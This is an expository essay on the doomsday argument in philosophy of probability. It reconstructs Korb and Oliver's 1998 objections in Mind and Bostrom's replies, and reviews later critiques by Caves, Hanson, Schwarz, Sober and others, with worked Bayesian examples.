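# Korb and Oliver's 1998 refutation of the doomsday argument, and the replies to it

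## The doomsday argument and the dispute in Mind

The doomsday argument uses a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, to draw a conclusion about how many humans will ever live. Writers in this debate put the rank of people alive now at about 60 billion. That rank is ordinary if humanity dies out fairly soon, but it belongs to a tiny and very early minority if humanity spreads through the galaxy and many trillions of people follow. Those who accept the argument, called doomsayers in the literature, conclude that a low birth rank is evidence for a smaller total. They think anyone who has estimated the risk of human extinction without considering birth rank has put it too low.

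Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver attacked this reasoning in *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1998. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in the same journal in 1999 with *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. Their disagreement depends on a few ideas from probability theory, and an example with two urns introduces most of them.

### Two urns

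The example comes from Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). One urn holds ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A player knows this but cannot tell which urn is which. The player draws a ball at random from the left urn and gets number 7.

Before the draw, the chance that the left urn was the small one was 50%. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in. The probability afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' theorem connects the two:

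P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H), the likelihood, is the chance of seeing E if H is true. Two rival hypotheses are easier to compare using odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The chance of drawing ball 7 is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one, so the ratio is 100,000. Even odds become 100,000 to 1, and the probability that the left urn is the small one rises from 50% to about 99.999%.

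If an urn holds N balls, each number from 1 to N has a likelihood of 1/N, and every higher number has a likelihood of zero. A smaller N spreads the probability over fewer numbers, so drawing any number that both urns contain favours the urn with fewer balls. In *Doomsday*, Lampton (2019) writes the likelihood of a birth rank the same way, despite rejecting the doomsday argument, which relies on it.

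Bostrom argues that drawing a 7 favors the small urn because a 7 is much more likely with that urn than with the big one. He is answering the objection that every particular number was improbable in the big urn, so nothing special follows from a 7. The player had almost one chance in two of drawing a ball numbered 11 or higher, which would have ruled out the small urn. If a high number would have reduced the probability of the small urn to zero, a low number has to raise it. Otherwise the player would hold a 50% belief that the draw could lower but never raise, which is incoherent. The exact number doesn't matter, because the evidence "10 or lower" has a likelihood of 1 for the small urn and 10 in a million for the large one, which gives the same ratio of 100,000.

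### From balls to people

The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people and the numbers with birth ranks. In *The Doomsday Argument*, chapter 6 of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever have lived or that 200 trillion will. For illustration, he gives the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. A birth rank of 60 billion is possible on both hypotheses, but its likelihood is 1 in 200 billion on the first and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, a ratio of 1,000. Prior odds of 5 to 95 therefore become 5,000 to 95, or about 53 to 1, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%.

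The arithmetic is correct given those likelihoods, but the likelihoods themselves are open to dispute. A ball has a 1/N chance of selection because someone draws from the urn without looking, whereas nobody drew a person from history. The argument therefore needs an extra premise in place of the random draw. Bostrom calls it the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA): one should reason as if one were a random sample from all actual observers in one's reference class. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, his seventh chapter (2002), Bostrom insists that SSA is a rule for assigning degrees of belief and involves no physical lottery for places in history.

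The reference class is the group of observers from which one treats oneself as a random sample. In the urn case it is obviously the balls the player might have drawn, but for a person the right class is not obvious. Bostrom lists several candidates in his reply to Korb and Oliver, including all conscious beings, all beings clever enough to follow the doomsday argument, and only those who have heard of it. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter, in his 2004 talk *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, would include extraterrestrials with intellects comparable to ours.

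The choice of reference class affects the answer because it changes both the total N and one's rank within it. Bostrom imagines someone who is sure that knowledge of Crick and Watson's work on DNA will last exactly as long as the human species. That person gets one probability of extinction before 2100 by sampling from all humans and a different one by sampling from humans who know about Crick and Watson, although both classes end on the same day. In 1999 Bostrom called the problem unsolved and serious for the doomsayer, and he seems to be right.

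People also differ from the urn player in that the player first draws a ball and then reads its number, whereas nobody spends time ignorant of roughly when they live and then finds out. Doomsayers reply that they are pointing out a consequence of a fact people already knew but forgot to take into account when they estimated humanity's prospects. Bostrom thought this reply good enough in 1996 but was more cautious by 2002. He wrote that to justify the likelihoods in this way, a doomsayer should be able to describe a situation in which someone has all the usual evidence about wars and asteroids but no idea of their own birth rank, and he did not think anyone had described one.

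### Carter and Leslie's version, and Gott's

Two different arguments are called the doomsday argument. The calculation above follows the Carter-Leslie version, named after Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. This version uses an empirical prior. One first estimates the danger from nuclear war, engineered disease, asteroid impacts and so on, ignoring birth rank, and only then applies Bayes' theorem. Leslie's own prior was about a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct within 200 years.

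The physicist J. Richard Gott's version has no such first stage and predicts a total from the present position alone. If now is a random moment in the life of some process, there is a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of the process is over, so that its future will last between one third and three times as long as its past. For 95% confidence, the range widens to between 1/39 and 39 times the past, because the middle 95% of a process starts when one fortieth is over and ends when one fortieth remains. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, so his rule gave a 50% chance that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

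If 60 billion people have been born so far, the 95% range for the number still to be born is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion. The rule also gives an even chance that the total number of births will be at most twice one's birth rank, a figure that Korb and Oliver emphasize.

Bayes' theorem gives the same even chance if the prior for each possible total N is proportional to 1/N. Multiplying that prior by the likelihood 1/N gives 1/N², which puts half the probability between one's rank and twice one's rank. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes Gott's prior as fairly standard in statistics, though contentious. Gott's rule can therefore be seen as the same Bayesian calculation with a generic prior in place of evidence about actual dangers.

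Bostrom thinks this is a fatal fault, and his example is persuasive. A member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, with the explosives already in the truck, should not predict Stonehenge's future from its age. Gott's rule might work when one knows nothing else, but people also know a lot about the threats to human survival.

### Probability shift and level of risk

The Carter-Leslie version gives a shift from prior to posterior probability, not a level of risk. In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the low birth rank always multiplies the odds on the smaller total by 1,000, so the posterior depends on the prior. A prior of 5% becomes 98%, a prior of 0.1% becomes about 50%, and a prior of 0.001% becomes only about 1%. In the last case, the doomsayer has raised the probability of the smaller total almost a thousandfold but still thinks it very unlikely.

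The size of the shift also depends on which totals one compares. Comparing 200 billion with 2 trillion gives a factor of 10, which would raise a prior of 5% for the smaller total to about 34%.

Someone who accepts the doomsday argument need not expect humanity to die out soon. According to Bostrom, Leslie believed firmly in the argument and still gave humanity a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy. Gott, working from position alone, put that chance at about one in a billion. The two seem to hold different views, so an objection that works against one may not work against the other.

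A small total number of births also does not have to mean an early catastrophe, since the argument counts births, not years. Carter allows for a gradual population decline as the alternative to disaster, and a much smaller population could last a very long time before even 100 billion more people were born.

### The exchange

Carter had the idea in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie heard of it second-hand and, by Bostrom's account, was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Gott arrived at his version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World* combined the argument with a long survey of the ways humanity might die out.

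Because Leslie worked from rumours, the standard presentation may not be quite what Carter had in mind. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, reconstructs a milder version from Carter's published work on related questions. In this version, we are unsure how often species like ours die early, and our birth rank is evidence about that frequency. Starting from even odds between 200 billion and 200 trillion people, the standard calculation gives the smaller total a probability of 99.9%. McCutcheon's gives it between 66% and 97% in four worked examples, depending on how our initial uncertainty about the frequency is spread. Birth rank still favours the smaller total, but how strongly is less certain than the urn example suggests.

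Korb and Oliver argued against the Carter-Leslie version of the doomsday argument in *Mind* 107 (April 1998). Bostrom replied in *Mind* 108 (1999), and Korb and Oliver responded in the same issue with the three-page *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking'*. Bostrom reworked his reply for chapter 7 of *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and addressed their response in a footnote.

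In the book he writes that he thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but that it is "crucial that it not be dismissed for the wrong reasons". He argues that Korb and Oliver dismiss it for such reasons.

Bostrom's reply reproduces the main passages of the 1998 paper with page numbers, and quotations from Korb and Oliver in what follows are taken from there. The division into five objections is also Bostrom's; an earlier draft of his reply sorted the same remarks into four. In his final numbering they are:

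1. The argument has a poor track record, because people who applied it throughout the history of a population would be right hardly more often than a coin flip.
2. Applied to the minutes of a reader's own life, it would imply that the reader should expect to die before finishing the article.
3. A sample of one is too small to make much difference to a reasonable prior.
4. Anyone who dislikes the predicted population can raise it as far as they please by considering a larger hypothesis space, the set of possible totals over which the prior is spread.
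5. No one is a random draw from the whole species, since a person's DNA could not have come before that of their ancestors.

The first four objections concern what the reasoning would lead people to believe if they treated themselves as random samples, and most of these can be checked with numbers. Only the fifth denies outright that a person can be treated like a ball drawn from the urn.

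## Objections about track record, sample size and priors

### Track record

Korb and Oliver start from a minimal standard, the Targeting Truth principle, which rules out any inductive method that in the actual world gives "no more guidance to the truth than does flipping a coin". They then imagine a population that died out after exactly 1,000 individuals, in which each member infers that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. The first 499 members are wrong, since even member 499 infers a total of at most 998. The other 501 are right, starting with member 500, who infers a total of at most 1,000. Korb and Oliver call this "a lousy track record for an inductive inference schema".

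Bostrom points out that 501 right out of 1,000 is slightly better than a coin toss. His more serious reply is that Korb and Oliver picked the boldest claim a doomsayer would still accept at even odds, and nobody should expect to gain much from a bet they only just accept. He suggests looser claims, such as each member inferring that the total is at most three times their rank. The 667 people from member 334 onwards would then be right. With a factor of thirty, 967 would be right.

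In these scores, the share of correct inferences for a factor of k is about 1 − 1/k, which is also the probability that Gott's rule gives to the claim: 50% for a factor of two, 67% for three and 97% for thirty. The members are right about as often as the rule implies they should be, which statisticians call being well calibrated. A well-calibrated rule should score about 50% on the claims it rates at 50%. If it rained on half the days when a weather forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain, that would count in her favour. Any good probabilistic method would fail Korb and Oliver's test if it were judged only on the claims it rates at about 50%.

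In their three-page comment of 1999, Korb and Oliver made two points in defence of the example. One, which is correct, was that a larger population makes the advantage over guessing as small as one likes. In a population of a million, for instance, 500,001 members are right and 499,999 are wrong. Bostrom replied in a footnote to *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that this misses his point, since the gain is small only because of the bet Korb and Oliver chose. The arithmetic supports him, since a factor of three still gives 666,667 correct inferences in the same population.

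Korb and Oliver also drew a comparison with Dutch books, sets of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Nobody thinks it wise to accept every fair bet, but the guaranteed loss still shows a fault in the person's probabilities. Korb and Oliver argued that doomsayers likewise cannot escape the objection by declining the poor bets and taking only the lucrative ones, because "their principles are advising them wrongly". Bostrom, who was not sure he understood the objection, answered that the victim of a Dutch book is bound to lose money, whereas the doomsayers in this example can expect to gain.

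He is right about that too, because fair bets should come out roughly level, and these do. If every member bets a dollar at even odds that the total is at most twice their rank, the group wins 501 dollars and loses 499. If they bet on at most thirty times their rank instead, Gott's rule gives a probability of 29/30, so a fair bet risks 29 dollars to win one. The 967 winners collect 967 dollars, the 33 losers pay 957, and the group gains ten dollars.

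None of this is evidence for Gott's rule. Half the members of any population belong to its second half, so the rule would achieve the same score even if birth ranks were useless for prediction. The physicist Carlton Caves, who has pressed this objection hardest, accepts in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that the rule works for something picked without regard to its age, but denies that it works once the age is known. For example, even if half the crowd at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, it does not follow that a 60-year-old spectator has an even chance of reaching 120.

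Caves proposed a bet on this point. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott would have gained $3,000 on average. He declined, saying that the rule applied to a random dog from the whole list. All six dogs had died by mid-2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

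Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day *Nature* published his paper in 1993. He later wrote in *New Scientist* that 36 had closed, all in agreement with his predictions. But these predictions were hard to get wrong. For example, *The Will Rogers Follies* had been open for 757 days, so the 95% range for its remaining run was 19 days to about 81 years. It closed 101 days later. Gott also included every running show, whatever its age, and Caves agrees that the rule works for that kind of sample.

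Caves's complaint is much weaker against the Carter-Leslie version, which Korb and Oliver set out to refute. Inferring "at most twice my rank" from rank alone is Gott's rule. A Carter-Leslie doomsayer predicting how long an old dog will live would start with what vets know about dogs' lifespans, and would not give it an even chance of reaching 24. The members of Korb and Oliver's population know only their ranks, so their record, good or bad, doesn't test an argument in which people must start with everything else they know.

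It is still uncomfortable that the earliest people get the wrong answer. In the example, the first 499 members are all wrong. A Cro-Magnon who applied the doomsday argument would have badly underestimated humanity's future. Bostrom concedes this in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* but does not think it counts against the method, because if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth, 90% of them will be right.

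Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend the same view with an example about countries. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing about the sizes of countries, and who began with a flat prior over their shares of the world's population, should be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. This person would be badly wrong without having reasoned badly. Any statistical model allows for unlucky data that lead to a false conclusion, which is acceptable as long as such data are rare. Brewer and colleagues note that in ordinary statistics the unlucky data are usually hypothetical, whereas here real people have them.

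The track record available today is also bound to look bad. A guess that the total number of births is at most twice one's rank fails as soon as enough people have been born, but it succeeds only when humanity ends. With 60 billion births so far, the guess has already failed for everyone with a rank below 30 billion and has not yet succeeded for anyone. This would be true whether humanity had ten years left or ten million. Korb and Oliver avoid the problem by imagining a population that has already died out, but then the score follows from arithmetic alone. Either way, the record cannot show whether the doomsday argument is sound.

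### A sample of one

Korb and Oliver say their main point is that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small. They write that whatever the sample turns out to be, the prior "is going to dominate the computation", unless one imposes "extreme artificial constraints on the hypothesis space". They accept Bostrom's figures for the two urns, but they think the probabilities can change that much only because there are just two urns.

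Bostrom answers with a short proof. Take any finite list of hypotheses, each with a prior above zero, and let h be the least likely of them. The bottom line of Bayes' theorem, the probability of a single observation e, is a sum over the whole list:

P(e) = P(e | h₁) × P(h₁) + … + P(e | hₙ) × P(hₙ)

Now suppose that, of the hypotheses on the list, only h makes e possible. Every term in the sum is then zero except the one for h, which equals the numerator, so the posterior of h is 1 however small its prior was. For instance, someone who discovered that their birth rank was 200 billion would have to reject every hypothesis on which fewer than 200 billion people ever live.

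Bostrom's proof is valid, and it refutes the claim that the prior dominates whatever the evidence. But it does not show that the prior fails to dominate given our actual rank. Bostrom can choose any observation for his proof, and his example uses a high rank, which eliminates small totals. The doomsday argument needs a low rank to count against large totals, but a low rank is possible under all of them. Our rank of 60 billion eliminates only totals below 60 billion, which nobody was considering.

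As with the urns, our rank changes the odds between two possible totals by the ratio of the larger to the smaller. Someone who is certain that the final total will be between 100 and 500 billion can therefore change the odds between any two totals by a factor of five at most. Someone who takes both 200 billion and 10²⁰ seriously has to change the odds between them by a factor of 500 million. The sample size is one in both cases, but a wider spread of hypotheses allows a bigger change. Korb and Oliver had this backwards when they said that only an artificially narrow hypothesis space lets a single observation matter.

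Brewer and colleagues have a point about strong priors. They describe the 1/N factor as "relatively modest" and imagine a woman who knows she is the last human alive. Counting backwards from the end, her rank is 1, so by the same reasoning she should favour hypotheses on which few people lived before her. But she would know a great deal about how many people had lived, so the 1/N factor would hardly change her estimate. We know much less about how many people are still to come, so our prior should be weaker than hers and our rank should matter more.

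Lampton has since defended the stronger claim that one sample gives no information about the total beyond a lower limit. His example is an Allied commander who captures one enemy tank and reads its serial number. Lampton gives every possible total N the same prior and adds up the likelihoods 1/N over each tenfold range above the observed rank. The sum for each range is about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A total between 10¹¹ and 10¹² is therefore as probable as one between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, and Lampton concludes that the rank cannot help us choose between them.

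Lampton's calculation is correct, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because the two ranges were not equally probable to begin with. The higher range contains a million times as many whole numbers, so a prior that gives every number the same probability makes that range a million times as probable as the lower one. After the rank is taken into account, the two are equally probable. A single observation has changed the odds by a factor of a million, as a doomsayer would expect. If the two ranges instead start out equally probable, with the probability spread evenly within each, the lower range ends up a million times as probable as the higher.

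### The uniform prior

The objection about sample size leads to the one about priors, that anyone can raise the predicted population "to an arbitrary degree simply by considering larger hypothesis spaces". In Korb and Oliver's example, the total number of humans could be 1 billion, 2 billion and so on up to 2,048 billion. These 2,048 hypotheses have equal priors, and the reader is the 60 billionth human.

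The rank eliminates the first 59 hypotheses and leaves 1,989. After the update, the probability of a total of i billion is proportional to 1/i. To find the mean, one multiplies each i by its 1/i, which gives 1 every time, adds up the 1,989 ones and divides by the sum of the 1/i:

1,989 / (1/60 + 1/61 + … + 1/2,048) = 1,989 / 3.539 ≈ 562

The expected total population is therefore 562 billion. Bostrom compares this with 994 billion before the update and says that the doomsday argument has cut the figure by over 43% in Korb and Oliver's own example.

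His comparison mistakenly sets a number of future people against a total that includes people already born. The 994 billion, which he gets by subtracting 60 from 2,048 and halving the result, is the expected number of people still to be born, but the 562 billion includes the 60 billion already born. Before the update, the expected total is halfway between 60 and 2,048, or 1,054 billion. In a like-for-like comparison, which appears in neither side's papers, the expected total falls from 1,054 to 562 billion, or by 47%, and the expected number of future people falls from 994 to 502 billion, or by about 49%. The mistake makes Bostrom's case look slightly weaker than it is.

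The table follows Korb and Oliver's advice to enlarge the hypothesis space. It repeats the calculation with an upper limit of a million billion and adds the chance that the total will be 200 billion or less. All the figures except the 562 billion are new calculations from Korb and Oliver's set-up. The "Before" figures exclude totals below 60 billion but do not yet apply the 1/N likelihood.

| Upper limit | Expected total before | Expected total after | Fall | Chance of 200 billion or less, before | Same chance, after |
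|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 billion | 1,054 billion | 562 billion | 47% | 7% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 billion | 500,030 billion | about 103,000 billion | 79% | 0.014% | 12% |

Korb and Oliver are right that raising the limit increases the expected total, from 562 billion to about 103,000 billion. But it also increases the proportional fall in the expected total when birth rank is taken into account, from 47% to 79%. With the higher limit, taking birth rank into account makes a total of 200 billion or less almost 900 times as probable as it was before. Enlarging the hypothesis space therefore lowers the doomsayer's final estimate of the risk but increases the probability shift, which is what the doomsday argument is about.

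Before his reply came out, Bostrom had noticed that the fall in the expected total grows with the upper limit. The economist Robin Hanson had cited work by Korb and Oliver as showing that, with a uniform prior, a low birth rank changes the expected total by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom (1998) replied in a mailing-list message that this holds only in special cases. If U is the upper limit, the expected total is about U/2 before the update and grows like U/log U after it, so the ratio of the two grows like log U, without limit. Hanson and Bostrom both had a point, because the ratio keeps growing but does so slowly. With a birth rank of 60 billion, the upper limit has to reach about 3 × 10¹⁹ people before the expected total falls by a factor of ten.

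In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a more careful version of Korb and Oliver's objection. He spreads a uniform prior over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After the update, a total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total somewhere between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000. Individual large totals are less probable, but there are vastly more of them, and Schwarz does not find it obvious that the result should disturb us. He seems right about the level of risk. With his prior and a rank of 60 billion, the chance that the total is 200 billion or less is only about 0.6%, though the update raised it from less than 1 in 10⁸⁸.

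Bostrom's main complaint is that such a prior is very hard to believe. Korb and Oliver give no reason for spreading the probability evenly. Bostrom thinks it fairly obvious that a total between 100 and 200 billion is much more probable than one between 10²⁰ and 10²⁰ plus 100 billion, but a uniform prior gives them equal probability. He adds that enlarging the hypothesis space has nothing to do with birth ranks. If that worked, it would work against any forecast of extinction. People who feared a nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have calmed themselves by considering more hypotheses about how many humans there would eventually be, even though the missiles would have been just as dangerous.

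The comparison is a good one, because someone who raises the upper limit under a uniform prior is moving nearly all of their probability onto enormous populations, not merely considering possibilities they had overlooked. They need a reason to do so. Doomsayers and their opponents should both take their prior from the evidence about actual threats. Bostrom (1998) had said the same to another correspondent on the mailing list, who wanted to give equal probabilities to a long row of urns.

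How much the birth rank matters still depends heavily on the choice of prior. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, prove that applying the 1/N likelihood always lowers the expected total, as long as the expected totals are finite and more than one total is possible. For priors proportional to 1/Nˢ, where a larger s puts more weight on small totals, they find that the expected total falls a long way only if s is between about 0 and 2.

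If the prior is proportional to 1/N³, the expected total falls by a quarter, from about 120 billion to about 90 billion. Someone with this prior already expected humanity to end fairly soon, so the rank adds little. If the prior is proportional to 1/N, as in Gott's version, and the upper limit is a million billion, the expected total falls by more than 99%, from about 103,000 billion to about 580 billion. Korb and Oliver's uniform prior is the case s = 0, at the edge of the range in which the doomsday argument has a large effect, so other priors would have supported their case better.

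A large shift can also occur without an artificial restriction to two hypotheses. Schwarz describes a case in which there really are only two. We have built a device that will either kill everyone or ensure that humanity survives among the planets for millions of years. The outcome depends on whether a certain digit of a physical constant is even or odd, and nobody has been able to measure that digit. A prior of 50% for each seems the only sensible choice. Suppose that 100 billion people will ever live if the digit is even, and 100 trillion if it is odd. Someone who applies the 1/N likelihood must then be 99.9% sure that the digit is even. Schwarz finds this conclusion unreasonable, as most people probably would. Since neither the prior nor a shortage of hypotheses is responsible for it, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the 1/N likelihood.

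## Whether a person can count as a random sample

Anyone who rejects the 1/N likelihood needs to explain how people differ from balls in an urn. Korb and Oliver argue that our bodies have a nearly fixed place in the order of evolution. A woman born in 1970 got her DNA from her parents, who got theirs from their parents, so she could not have been the tenth human or the 150 billionth. Korb and Oliver call the idea that anyone is a uniformly random pick from the whole species "beyond far fetched".

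### Genes and birth order

Bostrom accepts the biology but thinks it irrelevant. A table linking every human genome to a birth rank would only give people another way to learn their rank, besides checking the date and adding up past populations. His contact lenses also give him some information about his rank, because they show that he lives after 1900. Once he knows his rank, neither his genome nor his lenses change what it implies about the total number of humans who will ever live. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* compares this to drawing a ball from an urn, which is still a random draw after someone has examined the ball's molecular structure.

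This deals with DNA as a source of information, but Korb and Oliver could answer that the woman's rank was never open. Bostrom responds that SSA concerns only degrees of belief. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001), he doubts that a person has any objective chance of having a given rank. Any such chance would have reached 100% for one rank by birth. But a person can still be uncertain about something that is settled. A coin under a cup has already landed, but someone who hasn't looked should still be 50% confident of heads.

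People know roughly when they live, though, so they already know roughly what their birth rank is. An early draft of Bostrom's reply gets round this with a thought experiment called the amnesia chamber. Suppose you have forgotten everything that reveals your birth rank, and you learn that there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. You have no reason to think you are one of these people rather than another, so on each hypothesis you give every possible rank the same probability, which is the 1/N likelihood. Then you learn that your rank is 60 billion and update. You now have the same information as in real life, and the order in which you received it shouldn't matter. Bostrom concludes that you should already believe what you would believe on leaving the chamber.

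The fixed order of births makes no difference to this reasoning. In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers a later critic, George Sowers, with a dungeon of numbered cells. A machine tosses a coin and creates ten people for tails or a hundred for heads, one per cell. By SSA, someone who learns that their cell is among the first ten should be about 91% confident of tails. In one version, the machine creates everyone on the same day. In the other, it creates one person a day and kills them that evening, so nobody can be in cell 7 until the occupant of cell 4 is dead. Bostrom sees no reason to treat the two versions differently, because a prisoner who knows neither the day nor the cell number can't use the connection between them. This seems right even for someone who rejects the 91%, since a supporter of SIA would say 50% in both versions.

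### Hanson on amnesia

Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, objects to the amnesia chamber itself. He says that someone who is alive with amnesia already has evidence, since they wouldn't exist if humanity had ended before their birth. He imagines a touring musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and can't remember who he is. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but each of them spends three times as long in hotel rooms on tour as a musician without one. For every four musicians, the one with a lasting career accounts for as many hotel nights as the other three together, so the musician who can't remember who he is should put his chance of a lasting career at 50%, not 25%. Hanson thinks an amnesiac should be similarly optimistic about humanity, and that learning one's rank is low only cancels this optimism.

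The musician reasons correctly, but a doomsayer can agree with him, because both kinds of musician really exist and he could be any of them. But humanity has only one future, and if it is short, the trillions of later people never exist. Hanson therefore needs the further claim that one's own existence is evidence for a history with many people over one with few, which is the self-indication assumption (SIA). Bostrom argues that the amnesia story can't support that claim, since nobody can be unsure whether they exist.

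In a 1998 message to Hanson, Bostrom wrote that a person whose amnesia erased their birthday could still put the chance of a March birth at about 1 in 12, but a person who remembered only being a material object would no longer be a thinker who could assign probabilities. He concluded that nobody can treat themselves as a random sample of all material objects.

Hanson does nearly that in a paper dated twelve days later. In his toy model of four equally probable universes, a human occupies a certain place and time in three of them, and in one of those three humanity dies out almost at once. If the doomsayer divides each universe's probability among its humans and their descendants, being that human makes early extinction about 68% probable. (Hanson gives 72% through an arithmetical slip.) If he divides it among all places and times, including those that contain only rock, the probability is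 one third, the same as without sampling. Hanson prefers the second method because the first reminds him of souls waiting for God to choose their bodies. Bostrom thinks the second method requires people to imagine an ignorance that no thinking being could have. His restriction seems reasonable, but it comes from a thought experiment about what people can forget, and Hanson wants probabilities to be based on physics.

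### Leslie's two batches

The later version of Bostrom's reply leaves out the amnesia chamber and relies on an experiment from Leslie's 1996 book. Experimenters rear three people of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of the 5,003 and female, but you don't know which century it is or which sex is the larger group. Leslie says you should be almost certain that women are the larger group. If everyone bets that their own sex is the larger group, 5,000 people win and three lose.

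Leslie had already anticipated the genetic objection, warning against saying that your genes are female, so you were bound to find yourself female and have learned nothing about the batches. Bostrom calculates that if everyone reasoned this way and guessed at random, an average of 2,501.5 of the 5,003 people would win. Genes determine each person's sex in this experiment, and sex determines the century, much as ancestry determines birth rank, yet it still makes sense for each person to reason as a random sample of the 5,003. The genetic objection therefore fails, at least as a general reason for refusing to treat oneself as a random sample.

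But the experiment does not help establish the doomsday shift, as a new comparison, not taken from Bostrom's reply, shows. If the two arrangements were equally probable beforehand, SSA gives a woman odds of 5,000 to 3, or about 99.94%, that the women are the large batch. SIA gives her the same odds, because it favours hypotheses with more people and there are 5,003 people either way. In the doomsday argument the totals differ, so SIA multiplies the odds on 200 trillion people over 200 billion by 1,000 and cancels the shift exactly. So someone who rejects the doomsday argument because of SIA can accept everything Leslie says about the two batches.

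A small change makes the experiment more like the doomsday argument. Suppose the experimenters always rear three women first and then toss a coin to decide whether to rear 5,000 men. A woman who applies SSA reasons that she was certain to be female if there are no men, but had only 3 chances in 5,003 if there are. She becomes 99.94% sure that there will be no men. But if the experimenters ran this many times, half the women who bet on "no men" would lose. Counting winners was the main attraction of Leslie's original case, and here it favours leaving the probabilities at 50%. A doomsayer can object that the repetitions bring extra people into existence, whereas human history happens once. That may be a fair objection, but a doomsayer who makes it can no longer simply count winners and losers.

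Leslie seems never to have answered Korb and Oliver in print. The paperback of *The End of the World* came out in March 1998, a month before their paper. His abstracts for *Risking human extinction* (1999) and *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010) restate the doomsday argument without mentioning them. Bostrom's online *Preprint archive* of doomsday papers lists his own reply to them but none by Leslie. In his reply, Bostrom applied an argument that Leslie had published two years before the objection appeared.

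### Being born and being drawn from an urn

Other critics attacked the urn comparison without relying on genes. Leslie defended the doomsday argument again in *Philosophy* in January 2000, and Chambers (2001) replied in *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* that Leslie's urn comparison leads to a parallel "Ussherian Corollary". The paper's title and the reference to Archbishop Ussher, who dated the creation to 4004 BC, suggest a doomsday argument about the past. If being born is like being drawn from an urn, we should expect fewer people before us as well as fewer after us.

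Doomsayers probably have to accept some shift of this kind, but it need not be large. Suppose archaeologists were evenly divided between 50 billion and 100 billion past births, and everyone knew that another 100 billion people would follow. The totals would be 150 and 200 billion, so someone who knew only that they were born in the present generation would raise the probability of the 50 billion figure from 50% to about 57%. It is odd that people could learn about past populations by reflecting on their own existence, but no odder than the doomsday argument itself. The corollary has little practical effect, because we know far more about past populations than about future ones.

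In *Apocalypse not just now* (London Review of Books, 1999), a review of Leslie's book, Mark Greenberg points out that drawing ball 3 favours the smaller urn only if ball 3 was sure to be in it. Suppose an urn contains either all the balls from 1 to 100 or ten of them chosen at random. Ball 3 then has a 1% chance of being drawn in either case, so drawing it is no evidence that the urn holds fewer balls. Greenberg argues that people face the same problem. If you could have had any of trillions of ranks, you might well not have existed in a shorter history, and if you were certain to exist in the shorter history, your rank was never random. Bostrom's answer is that SSA samples only from people who actually exist, whichever history turns out to be the real one. This avoids the inconsistency, but SIA's supporters dispute the decision to leave out merely possible people.

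In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), the philosopher Elliott Sober treats sampling assumptions as factual claims that need evidence. He discusses Leslie's defence that urns are useful models of many other things. If Jim and Mike drive equally often, but Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none, one can ask how likely it would be to draw Jim's name from an urn twenty times in a row. Sober accepts this use of an urn because it represents each man's tendency to have accidents. But he thinks an urn represents nothing when applied to people's places in human history, because nothing has a tendency to assign those places at random.

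Sober also thinks that evidence counts against Leslie's assumption. The assumption implies that, among equally old organisations that still exist, those a person joined earlier in life will tend to close sooner. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later, so the Numismatic Association should close first. He gathers no data, but thinks there is clearly no such pattern. A doomsayer need not expect one, because people can join organisations only during their own lifetimes. The date when someone joins is therefore not a random moment in the life of an organisation that might last for centuries.

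Sober's case against Gott's rule is stronger. He compares Gott's 95% predictions to testing whether a coin is fair by checking that 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The rule also makes sharper predictions, such as that one in forty repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 should last at least another 1,950 years, which Sober doubts. It also implies that older things usually have longer left. Sober contrasts this with evidence the biologist Leigh Van Valen published in 1973, which suggests that the extinction risk of a genus or family does not depend on its age. Broadway shows fit Gott's rule better. Gott made predictions about the runs of 44 shows in 1993, and 38 of them had closed by early 2002. A referee for Sober's paper worked out that 20 of those 38 had been in the first half of their runs when Gott made his predictions, and 18 in the second.

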